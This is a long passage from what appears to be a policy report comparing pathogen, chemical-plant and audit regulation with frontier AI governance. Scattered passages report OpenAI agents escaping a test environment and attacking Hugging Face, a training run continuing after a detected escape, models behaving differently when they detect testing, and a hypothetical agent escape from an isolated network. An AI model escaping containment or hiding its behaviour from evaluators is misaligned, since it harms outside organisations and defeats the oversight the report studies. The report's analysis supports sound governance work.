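The HSE found that live virus had probably entered the site's drains from Merial's premises, although it could not be certain which laboratory was responsible. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that Merial had met its duty to treat the waste before sending it to the institute for final treatment. But the pipes in between were broken and heavy rain had fallen, so waste water probably leaked into the soil. The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source* (2007) adds that the site did not adequately control the movement of people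 and vehicles, which could have carried the virus out.

Here both the building and the procedures at the gate failed, since the drains were part of the containment. People on the site already knew the drains were in poor condition. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations afterwards, told a parliamentary committee that an independent regulator such as the HSE would have seen Merial's letters about the drains and made sure they worked. The regulator at the time was part of Defra, the farming ministry. Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak, said the Defra official had been "doing his best with limited resources", according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Sixth Report*. As at Fukushima, the regulator didn't make anyone fix a problem that was known before the accident.

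### What the permits cost

*Pathogen Security* describes a warning by the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the select-agent rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so make society more vulnerable to disease.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Beatrice Dias and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola, the number of authors and the amount of federal funding before and after the 2002 rules. The rules did not drive researchers away, as the number of papers and authors rose. But spending per paper rose to between two and five times its earlier level.

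The rules probably caused only part of that increase, because the government greatly expanded funding after the anthrax letters and new projects take years to produce papers. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research, since one good vaccine trial is worth more than many minor studies. Still, a cost increase of that size is a serious warning for anyone who wants to license AI research.

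Registration can also delay research. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 15 applications for new registrations to consider, two of them from 2019. It approved one of those two that year, and the applicant withdrew the other. Applicants may cause some of the delay, for instance by taking years to finish a building. Routine inspection is much faster. In 2025 the program took 19 working days on average to issue a final inspection report, and laboratories can usually keep working while they wait.

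Laboratories may also face several sets of rules for the same work. According to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, the Department of Defense and other agencies added their own stricter requirements.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams showed that they could alter H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. US policy on such experiments, often called gain-of-function research, has changed four times since.

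| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The White House pauses new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| December 2017 | NIH lifts the pause, and a health department panel starts to review such projects before they receive funding |
| May 2024 | The White House announces a broader policy covering more pathogens, to take effect a year later |
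| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement for that policy a day before it takes effect, and suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime |

The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories. CDC staff had handled anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead, and NIH staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold store. The pause would not have prevented either accident, because neither came from an experiment to make a pathogen more dangerous.

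During the pause, the government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write a long study of the risks and benefits. The study relied on poor data about how often people make mistakes in laboratories. The panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Either very little of this research was going on or the definition missed much of it, and the number of reviews doesn't show which.

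Trump's order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without one, leaving researchers unsure which experiments they could continue. Each change altered which research was forbidden, but none included a way to measure whether the previous rules had made accidents less likely or delayed useful work. An AI regulator could avoid this by deciding at the start what to count, such as escapes during testing and days of delay, and publishing the figures before it changes a rule.

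### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who can't obtain a virus from a laboratory might try to build one from made-to-order DNA. Many companies that sell it compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening applies at only one point of supply. It affects relatively few companies, and most customers never notice it.

American law doesn't generally require screening. The select-agent rules cover DNA or RNA only when it is a whole genome that can produce a listed virus, so they miss shorter pieces, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In 2024 the White House decided that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that screen. Trump's May 2025 order told officials to revise that policy too.

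Tests suggest that voluntary screening is easy to evade. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 sent them. The fragments were not a working virus, and few people have the skill to assemble one, but supply controls do little if nearly every supplier can be fooled.

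AI can also help people evade screening. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to function like the originals. The team did not test the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs were dangerous. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, which a law listing fixed sequences would not provide for.

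### Choosing precautions before the hazard is known

Several AI developers' frameworks are based on the idea of rising biosafety levels, as are the AI security levels covered in a later section. But while a laboratory can look up the right precautions for Ebola virus before a sample arrives, an AI developer finds out what a new model can do only during and after training, when the model is already on its computers.

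The closest biological comparison is therefore with people who don't know what they are handling. Hospital technicians encounter select agents in unlabelled blood, and the Beijing researchers thought their virus was dead. In Singapore in 2003, a student caught SARS while working on West Nile virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the infection to contaminated samples. All of them took precautions against the wrong hazard. OpenAI likewise underestimated its agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

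A developer could follow the approach of the 1976 NIH guidelines by keeping each new model in strict isolation, then relaxing the restrictions as tests showed what it could do. This would protect against a hazard that nobody had predicted, but it would also delay every model, including the harmless ones. Delay made up most of a rule's cost in the earlier break-even example.

Relaxing restrictions on AI would also be harder to justify than it was for genetic engineering. A mouse experiment could show whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus were dangerous, because bacteria behave the same whether or not they are being observed. Tests of an AI model are less conclusive, because a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

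The select-agent reporting rule would be easier to copy. It covers even harmless releases, whereas SB 53's threshold was too high to cover the attack on Hugging Face. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report every time an agent left its test environment. If OpenAI had noticed the earlier escapes that California alleges, officials would have learned of them before the attack.

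## Chemicals: plant safety, burden of proof and self-regulation

Researchers can compare stricter and looser rules for chemicals, whereas they can't compare licensed reactors with unlicensed ones. The United States and Europe have put the burden of proof on different parties, some American manufacturers joined a voluntary safety programme and others did not, and in 2023 Congress let the security rules for chemical plants lapse.

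### Who has to prove harm

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) left about 62,000 substances on the American market without requiring anyone to review them. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", taking account of economic costs, and then choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency could make a company test a substance only if it already had evidence that the substance might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it, and often only the tests could have supplied that evidence.

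Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new substance, but they only had to submit data they already held. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 15 per cent of these notices included health or safety tests. In almost 30 years, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the older substances and had restricted five.

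The asbestos case shows how heavy EPA's burden of proof was. After ten years of work, the agency issued a rule in 1989 that would have banned most asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save between 148 and 202 lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule. The judges objected that EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing but had not properly considered milder measures. Looking at individual products, they also found that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life saved.

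American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 tonnes a year by the late 2010s, partly because sick workers sued the manufacturers, some of which went bankrupt. This suggests that liability can drive a dangerous product off the market, but it did so decades after the workers had breathed in the dust.

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, puts the initial burden of proof on companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, or they can't sell it. Larger quantities require more tests. Older substances had to meet the same requirements in stages, ending in 2018.

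| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substances | Company gives notice and any data it has | EPA must reach a safety finding before manufacture | Company must supply data before sale |
| Older substances | Stay on sale unless EPA acts | EPA evaluates them in order of priority | Company had to supply data by 2018 |
| Restrictions | EPA proves unreasonable risk and picks the least burdensome remedy | EPA proves unreasonable risk, leaving cost out of that judgement | Authorities prove unacceptable risk, but users of certain listed substances must apply for permission |

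REACH has produced far more data than the 1976 act. By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. In a review that year, the European Commission estimated that registration for the first two deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, had cost €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion.

German government scientists reported in 2018 that roughly a third of the company files they checked for the highest-volume substances did not meet the data requirements. The EU originally had to check only 5 per cent of files, and later raised the minimum to 20 per cent. The evidence companies are required to supply may be poor, so regulators still need enough staff to review it.

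REACH has done less to speed up restrictions, because the authorities usually still have to prove the risk. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, calculated in *The Need for Speed* (2022) that the EU takes about a decade to control a harmful chemical.

It is also hard to show that Europeans are healthier as a result. Cancers can take decades to appear, and Europe and the United States also differ in their workplace rules and courts. Many companies sell in both places, so data they produce for Europe can also inform American officials. The comparison is therefore good evidence about who generates data, but it reveals little about how much harm each system prevents.

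### The American reform and its reversal in court

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016. EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy, can order tests more easily, and must decide whether a new substance is safe enough before anyone makes it. For new chemicals, this is grade 4. For older ones, EPA still bears the burden of proof, though it is lighter than before.

EPA struggled with the extra work. GAO found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA usually finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within 90 days, and blamed poor workforce planning. A Senate committee complained in 2026 that the process was "both uncertain and costly", according to IHMM (2026), a professional institute for hazardous materials managers.

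The courts also remain an obstacle. On 15 September 2026 the court that had decided the asbestos case struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of people stripping paint. The court found legal errors and too little evidence. EPA had selected the solvent for evaluation in 2016 and took nearly eight years to produce the rule, which lasted little more than two years. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey, calls the decision the most influential TSCA precedent since the asbestos ruling.

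Congress considered changing the act again this year. A draft by House Republicans would have sped up approval of new chemicals and narrowed the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The Senate's draft focused on new chemicals and was more modest, in the view of Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). Congress postponed both drafts as elections approached.

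A continuing resolution extended EPA's power to charge companies for chemical reviews, but only until 11 December 2026, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports. These fees pay for roughly a quarter of EPA's new-chemicals programme. A regulator that has to approve products before sale can become a bottleneck if legislators let its funding run out.

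An AI regulator that could demand tests only after showing that a model was dangerous would be in the position EPA was in after 1976. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would avoid this problem for the largest developers, but a suspension under the Act's emergency power could still fail in court, as EPA's rules did. Exempting existing models would also be risky, because a company could keep modifying an old model to avoid the tests for a new one.

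### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to cool the stored chemical, and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million in 1989.

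The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and surveys showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Members had to take part, but companies could leave the association or choose not to join.

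Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations in other industries have also imposed environmental codes where the public considers the industry unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Members of Responsible Care had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered matters such as emergency planning and pollution but set no targets for results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and nobody outside had to check the grade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled a single member for failing to follow the codes.

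King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work. Members might learn from one another, or their chief executives might be ashamed to report poor progress to their peers. But a careless company might also join for the good reputation and then do little, because outsiders would find it harder to distinguish it from other members.

They used the emissions that American factories must report to the EPA each year and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and about 160 were in 1996.

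Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better.

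Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, members kept reducing emissions at about their old pace, while non-members began reducing theirs faster, possibly because activists and officials turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Data on members alone would have made the programme look successful.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also measured routine pollution rather than accidents, which were too rare to judge a company by.

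Later research on accidents was more favourable. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced a plant's accidents by about 69 per cent. In a separate study, they estimated that it increased a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent. Companies under pressure over pollution were more likely to join, and the accident study used this to adjust for differences between members and non-members. The method is valid only if that pressure affected accidents only through membership, which is doubtful, because a manager worried about inspectors might also maintain equipment better.

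If both estimates are right, a plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary programme may help companies do what already serves their interests but have little effect when they would have to pay to protect outsiders.

By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The research contributed directly to the programme's improvement, according to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. King thinks successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, and to face a threat of government regulation or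 pressure from campaigners.

Results from the United States may not apply to Responsible Care elsewhere. According to *Voluntary Codes*, Canada's version was more rigorous than many others, and in many countries companies could belong to the trade association without taking part in Responsible Care.

### Hazard analysis at chemical plants

Congress took a stricter approach to accidents in 1990, when it told two agencies to write safety rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process-safety standard in 1992 to protect workers. EPA issued risk-management rules in 1996 to protect people nearby.

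Both rules require a company to analyse how its plant could fail. In one common method, a team of engineers and operators goes through the pipes and vessels and asks what would happen if the flow stopped or reversed, or if the contents became too hot. The team records the existing safeguards and recommends more where they look weak. The company must update the analysis at least every five years.

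The company also has to write procedures for starting, running and stopping the plant, train its staff in them, inspect equipment and investigate serious incidents. Before changing a process, it has to consider whether the change creates a new hazard. EPA also requires the company to submit a worst-case release scenario and a response plan. The requirements are lighter for simpler processes and for those where a release could not reach the public.

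Oversight of most such plants is substantive, even though a company doesn't need official approval to start one. Inspectors can later find the company's precautions inadequate, and the agencies can penalise the company or go to court to make it change them.

A similar rule for AI would require a developer to repeat its hazard analysis before weakening a model's safeguards for a test. OpenAI weakened safeguards in this way before the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis would take days or weeks, and the developer would not have to wait for a regulator. Like the risk assessments used for reactors, it would give less reliable results for AI.

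Rules that rely on lists can also miss serious hazards. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had filed a risk-management plan for the ammonia it also stored, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on EPA's list of chemicals requiring one. The computing threshold for frontier models can likewise miss dangerous models that fall below it.

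### What the accident figures show

Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). EPA describes these totals in one place as covering all regulated plants and in another as covering only the most strictly regulated ones, so the totals for all plants may be higher. If they cover all plants, the yearly rate fell from about 1.2 accidents per 100 plants to 0.7.

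The main rules were already about 20 years old in 2014, so they can't easily explain the decline between then and 2023. Better equipment might explain it, or companies might have become less willing to report. Recent attempts at stricter rules also contributed little. EPA added requirements in 2017 and repealed most of them in 2019. It added more in 2024, but companies have until May 2027 to meet most of those, and in February 2026 the agency proposed removing many of them.

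In *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, Darya Minovi (2026), a researcher who has campaigned for stronger rules, opposes the latest rollback and compares the repeated reversals to a never-ending game of ping-pong. Each reversal also makes it harder for researchers to tell whether a requirement works, because the requirement may be removed before companies have followed it for long.

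The most disputed requirement concerns safer technology, such as replacing a toxic chemical with a milder one. New Jersey has long had similar rules. When EPA dropped the requirement in 2019, one reason it gave was that New Jersey's accident rate was no lower than the national rate. In 2022, under a new administration, EPA decided that the state had too few accidents to support any conclusion, since the relevant industries had between zero and two a year.

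The second reading is more convincing. A state that averages ten accidents a decade would have five or fewer in about 7 per cent of decades by chance alone, so the effect of even a rule that halved accidents would be hard to distinguish from luck. There are fewer frontier AI companies than chemical plants in New Jersey, so a comparison of serious AI accidents between states would be even weaker evidence.

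EPA's case for the rollback resembles the break-even test described earlier. From 2014 to 2023, accidents cost an average of $278 million a year at the plants that would have to adopt safer technology. The requirement, including the necessary studies, would cost about $209 million a year, so it would have to prevent at least 75 per cent of the damage to justify its cost. EPA knows of no evidence that the requirement would prevent even half.

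But ten years of ordinary accidents don't include a disaster like Bhopal. Suppose such a disaster would kill 3,000 Americans, a loss of $30 billion at $10 million a life. A 1 per cent yearly chance of it would add $300 million to the expected damage, and the requirement would then have to prevent only about 36 per cent of the total. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true chance may be far lower, but a regulator who counts only past losses assumes it is zero.

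Outside audits would also cost much less than redesign. They would account for at most $7.5 million of the 2024 rule's $257 million yearly cost, while installing safer technology would account for $169 million. EPA nevertheless wants either to abolish the audits or to limit them to plants with at least two accidents in five years, because it lacks data showing that they prevent accidents.

### The security programme that lapsed

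From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security also ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to stop terrorists from stealing chemicals or attacking plants. Companies with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to report them. The department then identified the riskiest sites and required each to have a security plan, which its inspectors checked.

The programme relied on companies to report the chemicals on their sites. The warehouse in West held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but its owner hadn't told the department about it.

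Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection blocked the bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who considered the programme a burden, made the objection. Other critics in Congress questioned whether it was effective and whether it overlapped with other federal rules. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", since companies would not tear down fences they had already built.

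The industry disagreed. The National Association of Chemical Distributors complained that the lapse left plants to face security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Companies could not replace the programme's checks of their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist.

The agency that ran the programme, and wanted it restored, gives the fullest account of what stopped. Four months after the lapse, Kelly Murray (2023) wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of inspections. This weakens Paul's argument, because inspectors were still finding gaps after 15 years of regulation. At the old rate, they would have made about 6,400 more visits between the lapse and the end of November 2026.

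Murray's claim about terrorists is less persuasive. The agency had been checking about 9,000 names a month and had found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties since the checks began at the end of 2015. Murray concluded that it would probably have found another in the four months since the lapse. Ten in seven and a half years is one every nine months, which implies only about a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one in four months. The chance may have been somewhat higher, because the agency was checking more people by 2023 than at the start.

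Congress has not restored the programme, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. In GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), company representatives said the government's remaining chemical security staff had been in touch less often since personnel cuts. GAO recommended a voluntary way for companies to check their workers for terrorist ties. Its auditors visited five plants and interviewed six companies and three industry associations, too few to establish how security has changed across more than 3,000 sites.

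Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that three years without one would not show that Paul was right, and the end of inspections removed the best source of data on smaller failures. A legislature that repealed AI audits would have the same difficulty finding out whether the audits had mattered.

### The closest match to AI

Responsible Care is the most useful of these cases for judging American AI policy, because the White House accord also relies on companies to keep promises that no official can enforce. The comparison between members and non-members is also cleaner, because the companies worked in the same country and years, under the same laws. REACH and TSCA operate in different legal systems, and the plant-safety figures mostly compare one year with another.

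The accord is stricter than Responsible Care was in the 1990s because it includes external auditors. It also covers only six companies, which journalists and rivals watch closely, so a careless one would have more trouble hiding among the others. King and Lenox thought having fewer companies also helped nuclear self-regulation, though nuclear operators competed less than AI developers do.

The later accident study gives the accord's supporters their best argument, because they mainly want to prevent accidents. The argument is weaker for accidents that would mostly harm strangers or that nobody could trace to the developer.

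## Audits, inspections and safety cases

Even annual visits from the outside auditors promised in the White House accord might not make a company safer. Their effect depends on who writes the standard, who audits the company against it, who pays the auditor, and what happens to a company that fails.

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security regulation in industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. It found that regulation works less well when any of four elements is weak: an overseer with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. For years, an association of electricity companies ran voluntary standards for grid reliability, which some companies didn't fully follow. The association asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise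 companies that didn't comply.

### One model under three rules

A hypothetical developer is training a model called Heron, which is good at finding flaws in software. The developer tests it by running thousands of copies as agents on an isolated network. In its safety framework, the developer promises ten cybersecurity tests before release and "appropriate" monitoring of agents. In practice, employees read the agents' logs once a week.

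| | Disclosure rule | Compliance audit | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer | The government, or a verifier it licenses |
| Who checks | Anyone who reads the framework | An auditor who can see the developer's records | Experts who can see the records and test the model and its safeguards |
| What they learn about Heron | The promise to monitor agents is vague | The developer ran only eight of the ten tests | Weekly monitoring is too slow to stop an escape |

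The compliance audit does some good, because the developer has to run the two missing tests. But the auditor can't object to the weekly monitoring, since the developer never defined "appropriate". In an adequacy review, the experts might try to break out of the test network themselves. If they managed it in an hour, they could reasonably ask for live monitoring and an automatic way to stop the agents.

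An adequacy review is also easier to get wrong. Anyone can check that eight tests were run, but experts may disagree about whether an escape is likely enough to justify a safeguard that delays Heron by a month. A cautious reviewer might demand the safeguard anyway, because the reviewer will get the blame for an accident but lose nothing from the delay.

Companies' frameworks can leave out the dangerous stage of development altogether. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to externally deployed models and, only in some cases, to models the company uses internally. An auditor who checked OpenAI against that document alone might have had little to say about agents in a test environment.

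Developers have long been open to outside checks in principle. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all three of the policies it first compared expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms such as third-party oversight, but such an intention is hard to audit.

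### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

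Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half the plants for four changes:

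- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes reduced such false reports by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

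The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. An honest report could lead it to close a plant or cut off its electricity.

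The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI auditors have no equivalent of a pollution meter, and a lenient judgement about whether monitoring is adequate is harder to expose than a false reading.

That difficulty makes the auditor's independence more important. The FRONTIER Act would let each company hire its own verifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The government could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power on paper. California's idea of assigning auditors is closer to the system that worked. A second team could also repeat a sample of the first team's tests. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because a new team might need months to understand a developer's systems.

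### Whether more inspections help

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment by the same researchers with Gujarat's regulator. They doubled the rate of official inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had already been sending its inspectors where they were most needed. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty.

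Workplace inspections in the United States have had more encouraging results. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. Both estimates are imprecise, and inspections could plausibly have reduced injuries by anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent. There was no sign that they reduced jobs or sales.

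The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose dangerous workplaces for inspection by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

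Each inspection actually carried out prevented about 0.8 injuries and cost the government around $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented, excluding what employers spent on making their workplaces safer. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 2.4 injuries prevented over five years, or 9 per cent. The difference probably arises partly from how the researchers handled workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel also calculate that the programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

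Inspections by officials with the power to impose penalties can modestly reduce harm, and how much depends on which sites they inspect. There are few frontier developers, so an AI inspector's main choice would be what to examine inside each one. A test that uses thousands of agents with reduced safeguards deserves more attention than a routine update to a chatbot.

Nobody could repeat these experiments with whole AI companies, because five or ten companies are too few to detect a 9 per cent change. But a regulator could randomly select some of a company's many test runs to examine closely. Comparing the inspectors' findings with the company's reports on those runs would show how many incidents the company was missing.

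### Safety cases

Inspectors usually start from a list of requirements, but nobody has a reliable list for a new kind of AI model. With a safety case, the developer must instead explain why its system is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is new, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

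For Heron, the main claim might be that its agents won't harm outside organisations during testing. The developer could divide this into three smaller claims: the agents have no route to the internet, monitors will notice if the agents find one, and the run will stop before they can do damage. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim, or for a single failure that could defeat all three.

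In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student who works with safety engineers at the University of York, describes how engineers usually build a safety case. They first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. This work should begin at the start of development and continue until the system goes out of use. If engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, they miss risks they are responsible for.

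Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited in June but not noticed how badly shifts were handing over work.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators be required to show that their platforms were safe, and regulations followed in 1992. An operator could not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. This is grade 4 oversight, but the operator, which knows the platform best, has to work out how it could fail. Britain applied the rule to every platform, so there is no comparison group to show how many accidents it prevented.

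A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but it had missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise, and BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. He also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to do its job properly. He suggested calling the document a "risk case" instead, because someone asked to show that a system is safe may stop looking for hazards once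 the document seems convincing.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

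The guidelines include live monitoring that can alert an employee and automatically pause a run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would address the failure of 20 September, when a run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape. Developers would also keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines do not cover a model's release or its use inside the company.

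OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its internal checks can stop a release. But the company writes the standard, applies it and decides what happens after a failure.

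In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but that it might not be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a shared standards body by early 2027. Each company would then no longer write its own standard, but the industry would still write the shared one.

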